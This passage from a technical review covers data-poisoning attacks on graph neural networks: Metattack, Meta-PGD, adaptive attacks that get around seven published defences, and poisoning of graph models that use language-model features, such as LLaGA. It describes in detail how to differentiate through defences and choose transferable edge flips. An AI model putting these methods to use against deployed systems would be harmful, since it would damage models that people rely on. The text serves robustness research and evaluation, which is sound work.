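In Yoon and colleagues' tests, AtkSE did worse on all four graphs than Meta-Self, the attack it was meant to improve. GraD was about level with Meta-Self, except perhaps on PolBlogs, and its results on Cora varied by 2.4 points between runs. Liu's group ran its main tests on the whole graphs, whereas Yoon and colleagues used the largest connected components. That doesn't fully explain the different results, because GraD also came out ahead when its developers tested it on the largest components. Yoon and colleagues used the developers' code and published settings, which may suit other splits or versions of the data. They also had an interest in showing that their own attack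 was better. Still, someone who downloads AtkSE and runs it with its published settings may well get a weaker attack than Meta-Self.

It is unclear whether an independent group has tested Metacon in the same way. Metacon had the smallest gains of the three in its developers' tests, so a small change in settings could erase them.

The evidence against cross-entropy as an attack loss is stronger than the evidence for any one replacement. Geisler and colleagues reached the same conclusion about cross-entropy with evasion attacks, *EvA* with a search that uses no gradient, and Peng and Xu with poisoning. Peng and Xu's reversed KL divergence gained about eight points over Meta-Self on Cora, far more than GraD did when Yoon and colleagues ran it, though that result also comes from the developers' own experiments.

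## Meta-PGD: replacing the greedy search, and testing defended models

The corrections to Metattack's gradient and loss left its greedy loop in place. The loop makes whichever flip looks best at each step, so it can miss flips that do more damage together. Suppose flip 1 alone causes five errors, flips 2 and 3 cause three each, flips 2 and 3 together cause twelve, and flip 1 with either of the others causes eight. A greedy attacker with a budget of two starts with flip 1 and ends with eight errors instead of twelve. Algorithm 1 could in principle undo flip 1, but only if undoing it scored higher than every other flip. Removing a harmful edge usually lowers the loss, so the attacker would have to accept a less harmful graph temporarily to reach a more harmful one.

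Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the greedy search with Meta-PGD, a search over fractional edges, and used it in 2022 to test models with built-in defences. Most of the search comes from an earlier attack that tried to poison graphs without differentiating through training.

### Alternating between attack and training

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied PGD to edge flips in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. They treat PGD's fractional values as probabilities of flipping each pair of nodes. If the values add up to more than the budget after a gradient step, the attack moves them to the nearest point within it. It does this by subtracting the same number $\mu$ from every value, then setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A bisection search finds the $\mu$ that makes the sum equal the budget. With a budget of one flip, the values 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and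 0.1 become 0.63, 0.33, 0.03 and 0, so the weakest candidates reach 0 first.

For poisoning, Xu and colleagues turned the problem into a contest over one loss. If $P$ is the matrix of fractional changes and $W$ the model's weights, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{P}\ \min_{W}\ \mathcal{L}(W,\,A+P)$$

Each round takes 20 training steps on the weights and then one PGD step on the edges. The PGD step treats the weights as constants, so its gradient leaves out how changing the graph affects training. That effect appears only in the next round's weights. Training and the attack also optimize a single loss in opposite directions, whereas Meta-Self trains on one loss and attacks with another.

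Xu and colleagues compared the attacks on Cora and Citeseer, with 140 and 120 labelled papers and a 5% budget. The table gives the percentage of test papers that a GCN misclassified.

| Attack | Cora, fixed clean weights | Citeseer, fixed clean weights | Cora, retrained weights | Citeseer, retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 | | |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
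| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 | | |
| Alternating, cross-entropy | 26.4 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Alternating, margin loss | 26.0 | 34.7 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

On retrained weights, the alternating attack was about a point ahead of Meta-Self on Cora and level or behind on Citeseer. But those weights came from the alternating procedure, and Xu and colleagues warn that they may be poorly trained, which would add errors that the edge flips didn't cause. A poisoning test needs a new model fully trained on the finished graph.

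Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that, on that harder test, alternating is weaker than simply reusing evasion flips. They give no figures for this, and the method isn't among the poisoning attacks they list for their own experiments, so the conclusion is less well supported than their other results. It is still plausible, because the weights in an alternating search have trained on a long series of changing graphs and the owner's weights will not have.

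### Meta-PGD step by step

Meta-PGD keeps the fractional edges and the projection, and takes the gradient through a complete training run. With $\theta_T$ for the weights after training, as before, one round is

$$P^{(t)}=\Pi_\Delta\left[P^{(t-1)}+\alpha_t\,\nabla_P\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\left(\theta_T(A+P^{(t-1)}),\,A+P^{(t-1)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Pi_\Delta$ projects onto the budget and $\alpha_t$ is the attacker's step size. An entry of $P$ lies between 0 and 1 for an absent edge and between $-1$ and 0 for a present one.

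1. Choose a starting matrix $P^{(0)}$.
2. Train the model from scratch on the fractional graph $A+P$.
3. Calculate the attacker's loss, differentiate it through the whole training run, and move every entry of $P$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project $P$ so that the expected number of flips is at most $\Delta$. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 200 times in the attack on a plain GCN.
5. Read each entry's size as a probability and draw 100 graphs that all keep within the budget. Keep the one with the highest loss.

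Xu and colleagues drew only 20 graphs and discarded those that exceeded the budget. The expected number of flips is usually close to the budget, so a random draw would exceed it about half the time.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that starting from $P^{(0)}=0$ can keep the search from converging. This happens in the three-node example when the surrogate trains on L for one step and the attacker's loss counts only U. The harmful edges are L–V and U–V, whose effects cancel if the attacker adds both. Both edges start at zero with the same gradient, 0.378, and grow together until each reaches 0.5, where the gradient is zero and the search stops. U's loss is then 0.693, although adding just one of the edges in full would raise it to 0.974.

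A start at 0.2 for L–V breaks the tie. With a step size of 1 and a budget of one flip, the values develop like this:

| Round | L–V | U–V |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

U–V rises at first, because it looks harmful while L–V is still weak, and then goes back to zero. A greedy attack removes an edge it has already added only if the removal scores highest. Sampling would also have rescued the search that stalled with both edges at 0.5. A random draw from those values contains exactly one of the two edges half the time, so the best of 100 draws almost certainly has a loss of 0.974. Sampling can help much less on a real graph, where the attack has more than a hundred flips to choose.

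### What each attack keeps, and where it stalls

| | Metattack | Meta-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Kept between rounds | The graph with the flips made so far | A fractional change for every pair of nodes |
| Changed in one round | One edge | All pairs together |
| Revising an early choice | Only if undoing it has the highest score | Any value can fall back to zero |
| Typical trap | An early flip that combines badly with later ones | A flat point or local optimum of the fractional problem |
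| Main approximation | The slope at 0 or 1 stands for a whole flip | The sampled graph differs from the fractional one |
| Smaller budgets | One run covers them all | Each needs its own run |

Metattack needs one unrolled training run per edge flip, while the number for Meta-PGD does not depend on the budget. On the Cora ML graph that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, which has 5,069 edges, a 15% budget allows 760 flips, so Metattack needs 760 runs and Meta-PGD needs 200. At 2.5%, or 126 flips, Metattack needs fewer runs, and it produces the attacks for all smaller budgets along the way.

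In poisoning tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, but not in every case. It needed a step size of 0.01, a tenth of ordinary PGD's, and a cap on the length of the gradient. Against some defended models it stalled unless it started from the flips found for another model. Against the GRAND defence, it was strong only when it started from flips found against ProGNN, not from those that had worked on a GCN. The researchers suspect that the search was getting stuck in a local optimum.

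### Attacking the defence itself

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 papers that propose robust graph neural networks and chose seven, usually the most cited of each type, before running any experiments. Researchers had almost always tested such defences with a transferred attack, calculated on a plain, often linear, GCN. The 2022 tests instead used adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker knows the model, its weights and the data, and the attack loss in the paper's formula uses the nodes' true classes, like the oracle of 2019. This attacker knows far more than Metattack's, and the aim was to find the worst case.

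A meta-gradient attack on a defended model has to unroll that model's training, but many defences contain a step with no useful derivative. In those cases the attacker differentiates a smoother substitute, then tests the resulting graph on the unmodified defence.

| Defence | Idea | Change made for the poisoning attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with few features in common | None needed, as edges that the filter would delete have zero gradient |
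| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation | Approximated how much of each flip survives |
| ProGNN | Learns a corrected graph | Left out the low-rank penalty, started from flips found for a GCN |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly masked copies of the features | Used one copy per step, with the same random seed every round |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | Let gradients pass for edges that the filter removes |
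| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions | Enlarged a small constant to avoid numerical errors |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a soft median | Extended a distance calculation to all nodes, so that absent edges have a gradient |

SVD-GCN shows why the substitute matters. Its low-rank approximation keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix and filters out most of the flips that an attack on a plain GCN would choose. The derivative of the approximation itself is very unstable. If $\delta A$ is the matrix of flips, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the approximation of the attacked matrix by

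$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx\mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ Q$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $Q_{uv}$ measures how much of a change between $u$ and $v$ the retained patterns can express. The clean part is constant, so only the simple second part needs a derivative. The attack then learns to add edges between nodes with many links, because those survive the filter. Metattack on a plain GCN tends slightly the other way, towards nodes with few links.

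They left out defences that use adversarial training. An adapted poisoning attack on such a defence would have to unroll a training run that itself contains many attacks, which takes too much computation. They also doubt that adversarial training makes sense under poisoning, because the model would learn to resist changes to a graph that has already been altered, which might even reinforce the damage.

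### How much robustness was left

The models trained on 10% of the nodes in each of the five splits of Cora ML and Citeseer, with 10% for validation and 80% for testing. For each budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues kept only the strongest attack they tried, including flips borrowed from attacks on other models. This gives each model a single curve $c(b)$ of accuracy against budget. They tuned the plain GCN as carefully as the defences, to avoid comparing against a weak baseline. The tuned GCN has 64 hidden units instead of the usual 16, doesn't randomly switch off units during training, and has a stronger penalty on large weights.

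The score is again RAUC, with $a_{\text{MLP}}$ for the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph:

$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c)=\int_0^{b_0}\left(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\right)db$$

The budget $b_0$ is where the curve falls to $a_{\text{MLP}}$. Beyond it, the owner would do better to discard the edges, so nobody has to choose a largest budget by hand.

Adapted attacks lowered the score by 40% on average compared with transferred ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. That average combines poisoning with evasion, and global attacks with attacks on single nodes, which the paper scored with a plain area under the curve, so it doesn't measure meta-gradient attacks alone. A 40% lower score also doesn't mean accuracy is 40 points lower. Suppose a model has 83% accuracy on the clean graph, a graph-free network has 60%, and the model's accuracy falls linearly as the attack budget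 grows. If a transferred attack needs a 10% budget to bring the model down to 60% and an adapted one needs 6%, the score falls by 40%. At a budget of 2.5%, accuracy would be about 77% under the transferred attack and 73% under the adapted one.

Those figures are invented, but the real gaps look similar in size. For global poisoning on Cora ML with 2.5% of edges changed, Mujkanovic and colleagues plot the accuracy of the GCN and the defended models on an axis marked from 72% to 78%, without printing each value. The exception is SVD-GCN, whose accuracy the adapted attack reduced to 24% with only 126 flips. Random guessing among the seven classes would be right about 14% of the time.

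Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about level with it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, and GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. The defences may be even weaker than measured, because the adapted attacks on them were new, whereas several researchers had already developed attacks specifically for the GCN. However, they tuned all the models on a single random split, which adds some noise to the comparison.

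Testing a defence on a graph that Metattack poisoned using a plain linear surrogate measures how well the defence handles flips aimed at that surrogate. This understates the harm that an attacker who knew the defence could do. When the researchers applied each model's strongest flips to every other model, the attack built for a model did the most harm to it in 15 of 16 cases. Different defences were vulnerable to different flips. Attacks on all the models mostly added edges, but deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC.

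Attacks could still transfer well from a better surrogate. Edge flips made for ProGNN harmed many other models, and in all cases the stronger of the attacks made for RGCN and ProGNN was nearly the best transferred poisoning. An attacker who doesn't know the target could therefore train a defended model as the surrogate. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a first test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust, but passing them all is weaker evidence, since SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs made for it.

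### Optimisers and random seeds

Metattack was nearly always weaker when the unrolled training used Adam. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 and at most 100 steps worked better. The researchers don't explain why, but Adam's update rule suggests a reason. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. In the first step, that estimate equals the gradient's size, so the weight moves up or down by the learning rate, however large or small the gradient is.

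In the three-node surrogate, which trains for a single step, Adam with a learning rate of 1 moves the weight from 0 to 1 on the clean graph and to $-1$ once L–V is present. Adding the edge raises U's loss from 0.313 to 1.313, twice the rise under plain descent. But after a tiny change to L–V, the weight still goes to 1, so the meta-gradient for this harmful edge is practically zero. Over many steps, Adam's averages mix gradients from different steps, so the cancellation is no longer complete, though some of it probably remains.

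The owner usually trains the model with Adam, as was done for the GCN in these experiments. So the attacker did better with a training run less like the owner's, much as unrolling ten steps sometimes did better than unrolling a hundred in 2019. Anyone testing a defence with Metattack should try both optimisers, because a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is.

GRAND masks different features in every training step. If the masks also change from round to round, the meta-gradient changes with them and the search can't converge. Fixing the seed for all rounds of Metattack and Meta-PGD solved this. Flips transferred to ProGNN, however, overfitted to a single seed and needed several to work in general. Testing with new seeds checks that the result doesn't depend on the seed used in the search.

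### Evaluations since 2022

Transferred attacks have remained common. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) still describes Metattack as computed on SGC, a linear version of the GCN. In *GPromptShield*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) study graph prompts, which are small learned additions to a graph's features that adapt a pre-trained model without changing its weights. They test these prompts against Metattack and against adaptive attacks, which they describe as one custom attack for each of seven types of defence, as in the 2022 study. Because those attacks were built for other defences, using them against graph prompts is also a transfer test, though a harder one than using Metattack alone.

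Wang and colleagues went further in testing their defence, RGDM, which generates an augmented graph for another model to train on. In one test, Metattack changed 25% of the edges after the augmentation, in the graph used for training. In another, the attack differentiated through a smoothed version of the step that selects edges. In the first test, on Citeseer, a model called SG-GSR was 3.9% more accurate with RGDM than without it. This compares two defended models under an adapted attack, so it doesn't show how much adapting the attack reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues claim robustness only to the attacks they tried, at the 25% budget.

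In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues ran the block-sampling attack PR-BCD against single nodes, once with a fixed surrogate and once directly against the defended model, and found only marginal differences. With one edge flip per target on Cora, the fixed-surrogate version made a retrained GCN misclassify 32.8% of targets, but GNNGuard only 8.9%. Running a standard attack directly against a defended model is a weaker test than adapting the attack to the defence, and the benchmark explicitly excludes attacks built to get around a defence's core mechanism. In 2022, the extra damage came from adaptations of this kind, such as letting gradients pass through GNNGuard's filter.

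None of these four studies compares Meta-PGD with Metattack, so they don't confirm or overturn the 2022 ranking of the two. Meta-PGD's lead was small and depended on the model, and choosing the wrong optimiser or surrogate could weaken an attack by much more than that lead.

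## The attack on models that use language models, and on link prediction

The defended models in the 2022 tests represented each paper by the words it contains. Many newer models use vectors from a language model instead, and some use the language model to predict the class. Two recent studies trained such models on poisoned graphs, and a third used a meta-gradient to attack link prediction, where a model predicts which pairs of nodes are connected. Together, the studies test whether edge changes chosen to harm a small linear surrogate also harm models with different features, architectures or tasks.

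### Poisoned edges and language-model features

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) combines eight ways of turning text into vectors with three networks (a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE) and trains the resulting 24 models on poisoned graphs. The vectors replace the feature matrix $X$, and the network then trains as usual. Some vectors come straight from a large language model such as LLaMA-2 (7 billion weights), and others from smaller models fine-tuned on each dataset, such as E5-Large (300 million). In a method called TAPE, GPT-3.5 predicts each paper's class and explains its choice, and a smaller model turns the paper's text and the explanation into a vector. All of these language models date from 2024 or earlier.

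The experiments used Cora, PubMed and samples of two larger graphs: ogbn-products, which links Amazon products that customers bought together, and Tape-arxiv23, which contains computer science papers from 2023 or later. Nettack and two other attacks targeted single nodes. The global attacks were Metattack at 5% and 20% of the edges, DICE at 10% and 40%, and PGA, which uses its budget on nodes that are easy to misclassify. Ma and colleagues ran them in DeepRobust and don't name the surrogate. All 24 models trained on the same altered graphs, so the edge flips weren't chosen with language-model features in mind. Because the attacks are transferred, the results are an optimistic estimate of robustness.

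The table shows a GCN's accuracy, in percent, before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

| Graph | Plain features | E5-Large | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 → 74.6 | 84.4 → 80.6 | 81.6 → 77.4 |
| PubMed | 86.2 → 74.1 | 93.1 → 84.7 | 87.9 → 73.1 |
| ogbn-products (sample) | 66.0 → 63.8 | 85.0 → 83.2 | 83.7 → 81.8 |
| Tape-arxiv23 (sample) | 57.7 → 51.0 | 73.1 → 70.0 | 71.5 → 64.8 |

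With E5-Large, the GCN lost fewer accuracy points than with plain features on all four graphs, and TAPE did about as well. LLaMA-2's vectors were less reliable. The GCN lost more points with them than with plain features on PubMed, and the same number on Tape-arxiv23. Ma and colleagues emphasise accuracy after the attack, where the best model on Tape-arxiv23 beat plain features by a relative 39.78%. The absolute gap is 20 points, 17 of which were there before the attack.

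The attack was surprisingly weak. With a 20% budget, it lowered the plain GCN's accuracy on Cora by 6.4 points, while DeepRobust's developers measured a drop of 34.4 points with the same budget, library, and proportions of training and test nodes. Ma and colleagues used a wider GCN, with 256 hidden units, and their version of Cora includes small components that the other leaves out, but these differences seem too minor to explain a fivefold gap. On PubMed, a 20% budget is almost 8,900 flips, and the exact attack would need an unrolled training run for each, so Ma and colleagues may have used an approximation. Whatever the reason, the attack barely affected the undefended model, so the test can't show much about how well the other models resist it.

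Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage to better vectors. They found that a PubMed paper's nearest neighbours by vector similarity belonged to its class 76% of the time with plain features and 93% with E5-Large. If a paper's text nearly determines its class, false links matter less, as long as the network can ignore them. With E5-Large, GraphSAGE, which keeps a paper's own features separate from those of linked papers, fell only from 94.1% to 93.9% on PubMed.

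That result also suggests that the poisoned GCN, at 84.7%, did far worse than a classifier that used E5-Large's vectors and ignored the citations. Ma and colleagues don't report such a classifier, but it would probably score close to GraphSAGE's 94%. Good vectors don't always protect a model, however. ModernBert's vectors also score 93% on the nearest-neighbour measure, yet a GAT that used them fell from 94.3% to 79.2% on PubMed, a larger drop than with plain features.

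An attacker can also change the text. Ma and colleagues paraphrased the training papers in addition to applying Metattack's edge flips. On PubMed, this further reduced the accuracy of the GCN with E5-Large features, from 84.7% to 77.1%. Accuracy with plain features fell only from 74.1% to 73.4%, so the lead of the language-model features shrank from about 11 points to 4. On Cora, the paraphrasing made almost no difference. *GRAPHTEXTACK*, a 2025 attack on models that use language-model features, injects new nodes, taking both their links and their text into account.

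The vectors can also help the defender. Ma and colleagues deleted every edge between nodes with dissimilar vectors, which raised the accuracy of the GCN with E5-Large on PubMed from 84.7% to 94.0%, slightly above its accuracy on the clean graph. This filter applies the idea behind Jaccard-GCN to better features. An attacker who knew about the filter could avoid adding edges that it would delete, but Ma and colleagues didn't test such an attacker.

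### Had the language models seen the papers?

Cora, PubMed and ogbn-products are older than the language models. If a model's training data included the papers and pages that mention their topics, its vectors might encode the correct labels. Ma and colleagues therefore included Tape-arxiv23, whose papers date from 2023, because GPT-3.5's training data end in September 2021. On this dataset, the GCN still lost less with TAPE and E5-Large, about 3 points compared with 6.7 with plain features. The check is weaker for ModernBert and other models from 2024, whose training data may include papers from 2023.

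Plain features did better relative to the others on Tape-arxiv23 than on the three older graphs, so leakage may have inflated the others' advantage on the older graphs. Ma and colleagues tested this by drawing between 0% and 100% of E5-Large's fine-tuning data from the test set. More overlap raised accuracy under attack but hardly changed the share of accuracy that the attack removed, and the advantage remained with no overlap. They conclude that leakage doesn't explain most of the robustness. However, the experiment leaks test data during fine-tuning, which is not the same as the papers having been in a model's pretraining data.

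An earlier study of evasion, *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models(LLMs)* (2024), found a smaller advantage for language models at realistic budgets. Only four language models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than plain word features did when 5% of Cora's edges were changed, compared with seven when 25% were changed.

### LLaGA: retraining the projector on altered sequences

Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested a model much further from a GCN. In LLaGA, a language model reads a description of a node's surroundings and names the class. The language model is Vicuna-7B, whose weights stay frozen. Only a projector trains, a two-layer network that turns node vectors into the kind of vectors that Vicuna uses for words. The poisoning test has five steps:

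1. Train a linear two-layer GCN as the surrogate, and use Nettack or Metattack to change 10% of the edges.
2. For each paper, sample up to ten neighbours from the altered graph, then up to ten neighbours of each of those, and so on to a fixed depth. Fill empty places with placeholders, so that every paper's tree has the same shape.
3. Write the tree out as a sequence of node vectors, in which each position always stands for the same place in the tree. Add information about each node's position in the whole graph.
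4. Retrain the projector on these sequences.
5. Give the projected sequences to Vicuna and compare its answers with the true classes.

In the evasion test, the projector trains on sequences from the clean graph. Olatunji and colleagues ran Nettack on randomly chosen test nodes and combined the results. They used 60% of the nodes for training and averaged over three runs. The table gives LLaGA's accuracy.

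| Graph | Clean | Nettack, poisoning | Metattack, poisoning | Nettack, evasion | Metattack, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Citeseer | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| PubMed | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The flips transferred, but poisoning did much less harm than evasion. Under Metattack, LLaGA lost 10 points on Cora when the projector was retrained and 45 when it wasn't. The 2019 weight-swap test found the reverse, where a GCN with clean weights lost only 2 points on the poisoned graph. Olatunji and colleagues credit LLaGA's resistance to poisoning to robust representations and the extra context from the language model. Both are also present under evasion, so they can't explain the difference. It probably comes from retraining, since a projector that has seen false neighbours in the training sequences can learn to rely on them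 less, and the attack can't change Vicuna's frozen weights.

The split also matters, because the trained weights are harder to distort when there are many correct labels. Cora has about 1,600 training papers here, and a 10% budget is 543 flips, or about one for every three labelled papers. There may also be a problem with the attack, because Olatunji and colleagues' appendix describes Metattack's inner problem as training on the original graph, which is the evasion problem. This may be loose wording, but if they ran the attack that way, their poisoning figures come from flips chosen for evasion.

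They also tested GraphPrompter, which encodes the graph with a GAT and passes each paper's text separately to a frozen LLaMA-2. They judge it more robust than LLaGA because edge flips don't change the text. The evasion results support this, but poisoning with Metattack lowered GraphPrompter from 0.90 to 0.85 on PubMed, while LLaGA lost only 0.01. Replacing Vicuna with LLaMA-2 in LLaGA changed none of the results much.

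LLaGA fills empty places in a tree with placeholders, and an attack designed for it occupies those places by linking sparsely connected papers to distant, heavily cited ones. On Cora, this poisoning lowered accuracy to no less than 0.82, a weaker result than that of Metattack's transferred flips. On PubMed it lowered accuracy to 0.81, against 0.89 for Metattack. On ogbn-arxiv it lowered accuracy from 0.73 to 0.42, but Olatunji and colleagues didn't run Metattack there. They state a 10% limit for all experiments, but the printed algorithm adds links to fill placeholders without checking any limit, so the comparison may favour the new attack. Even so, LLaGA's small losses under Metattack make it look more robust than it is.

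### Link prediction with an unrolled autoencoder

*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* attacks a variational graph autoencoder (VGAE). This model uses graph convolutions to describe each node by a probability distribution over short vectors, then predicts from two nodes' vectors whether a link joins them. The attacker doesn't know the victim's layers or settings but trains a VGAE too, so the attack doesn't depend on transfer to a different kind of model.

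The classification loss gives way to a loss on links. For a target pair $t$, let $Y_t$ be 1 if the link exists in the original graph and 0 if not, and let $\hat{p}_t$ be the predicted probability of a link. The attacker raises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}=-w\,Y_t\ln\hat{p}_t-(1-Y_t)\ln(1-\hat{p}_t)$$

The weight $w$ is the ratio of absent to present links, about 670 on Cora. It keeps the many absent links from outweighing the few present ones in the loss. The attack model trains on the same kind of loss over all node pairs.

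After each training epoch, the attacker adds the current attack loss to a running total. When training ends, the attacker computes a single gradient of that total with respect to the adjacency matrix, uses it to rank all the node pairs, and flips the highest-ranked pairs whose gradient sign permits a flip until the budget is used up. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the derivative passes through the weight updates. If it doesn't, the method is close to the summed approximation of 2019. Either way, the attacker never retrains between flips, so it could make two flips that cancel each other, like L–V and U–V in the three-node example.

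The main tests target one link at a time, with 20 attempts per setting. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the attacker could change 5% of the links.

| Attack | False link, Cora | False link, Citeseer | False link, PubMed | Missed link, Cora | Missed link, Citeseer | Missed link, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Metattack | 70 | 70 | 65 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
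| New attack | 100 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The new attack is clearly better at making the VGAE predict a link that doesn't exist. Its lead over Metattack at hiding a real link is one or two successes in 20 attempts, which could be chance.

The budgets are large for a single target. Even 1% of Cora's links is 54 flips, and its average paper has four links, so the attacker can rewire the neighborhoods of both endpoints. That would explain why success hardly rises between 1% and 5%. The pseudocode also has no rule against adding the target link, which would train the VGAE directly to predict it. If the experiments allowed this, a success rate of 100% is unsurprising.

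For untargeted attacks, the researchers measured the drop in average precision and in ROC-AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random real link above a random absent one. They plotted the results without giving the values and said their attack did slightly better than the others.

### How much of the damage carries over

Edge flips chosen to attack a GCN surrogate can also harm models with other architectures. LLaGA lost 10 points on Cora and 8 on Citeseer but almost nothing on PubMed. Transfer to DeepWalk was also uneven in 2019. The damage was usually smaller with new features than with plain ones, but seldom zero. Neither study measures how much of the flips' effect is lost in transfer. Ma and colleagues' flips were already weak against an ordinary GCN, and Olatunji and colleagues didn't train a GCN on their poisoned graphs.

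We still don't know whether edge flips chosen to harm classification also harm link prediction. The new link attack uses a surrogate of the same type as its victim, so its success is not evidence about flips chosen using a linear classifier. The Metattack baseline might be evidence, since it did much better than random rewiring, but the researchers don't explain whether it kept its classification loss or used the new one.

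An adapted attack would be easy to test on a GCN that uses language-model features. The vectors are fixed before the GCN starts training, so an attacker who can read the papers could put the same vectors into the surrogate's $X$ and run Metattack unchanged, without differentiating through the language model. Ma and colleagues already assume an attacker with access to every paper's text. An adapted attack on LLaGA would be harder to test, because the gradient would have to pass through a model with 7 billion weights at every step of the projector's training, and through the random sampling of neighbours.
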